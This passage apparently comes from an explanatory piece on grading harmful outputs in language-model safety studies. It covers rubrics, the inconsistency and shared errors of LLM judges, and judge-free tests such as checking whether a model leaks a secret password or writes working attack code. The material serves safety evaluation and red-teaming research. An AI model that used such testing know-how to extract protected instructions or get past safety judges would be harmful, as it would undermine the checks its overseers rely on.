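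A rubric (a written list of criteria) makes such choices explicit. For the burglary answer, it might give one point for naming the right tool, another for explaining how to use it, and a third if the method works on locks that shops still sell. Graders who disagree can then see which criterion they disagree about. Cunningham and colleagues' test at Anthropic was loosely similar, since it compared the detail in an answer with what an unprotected model would give.

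A rubric can't guarantee consistent grading, however. All twelve of Zhang's sets of instructions contained the same rubric, yet rewording the instructions still changed the harm rate. Half of the sets had the judge assess each claim separately, which lowered the average harm rate from 13.6 to 10.7 percent, a much smaller change than rewording caused. A judge may also fail to apply a rubric that conflicts with its training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned. An operator who permits detailed locksmithing history therefore can't assume that a judge will follow that policy just because it is in the instructions.

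Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three judges all misclassified a response, the fourth judge's accuracy was in some cases only 17 percent, far below its usual level. The average of the four judges' scores didn't clearly match human ratings either. A second judge that wasn't used in training is still useful, because a gain that disappears when that judge does the scoring is probably an artefact of the first judge.

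Some tasks can be scored without an opinion about harm. Researchers could give a model a random password, tell it never to reveal it, and search the output for that string. They could also ask a model for cyberattack code, run it against a test machine, and see whether it breaks in. Either test could compare steered and unsteered models without a judge whose errors might change with the style of the text. The password test would need to catch a password spelled backwards, and the attack test would count faulty code as harmless even if a skilled user could repair it. Hate speech and encouragement of self-harm have no such test, so studies of them still have to rely on someone's judgement.
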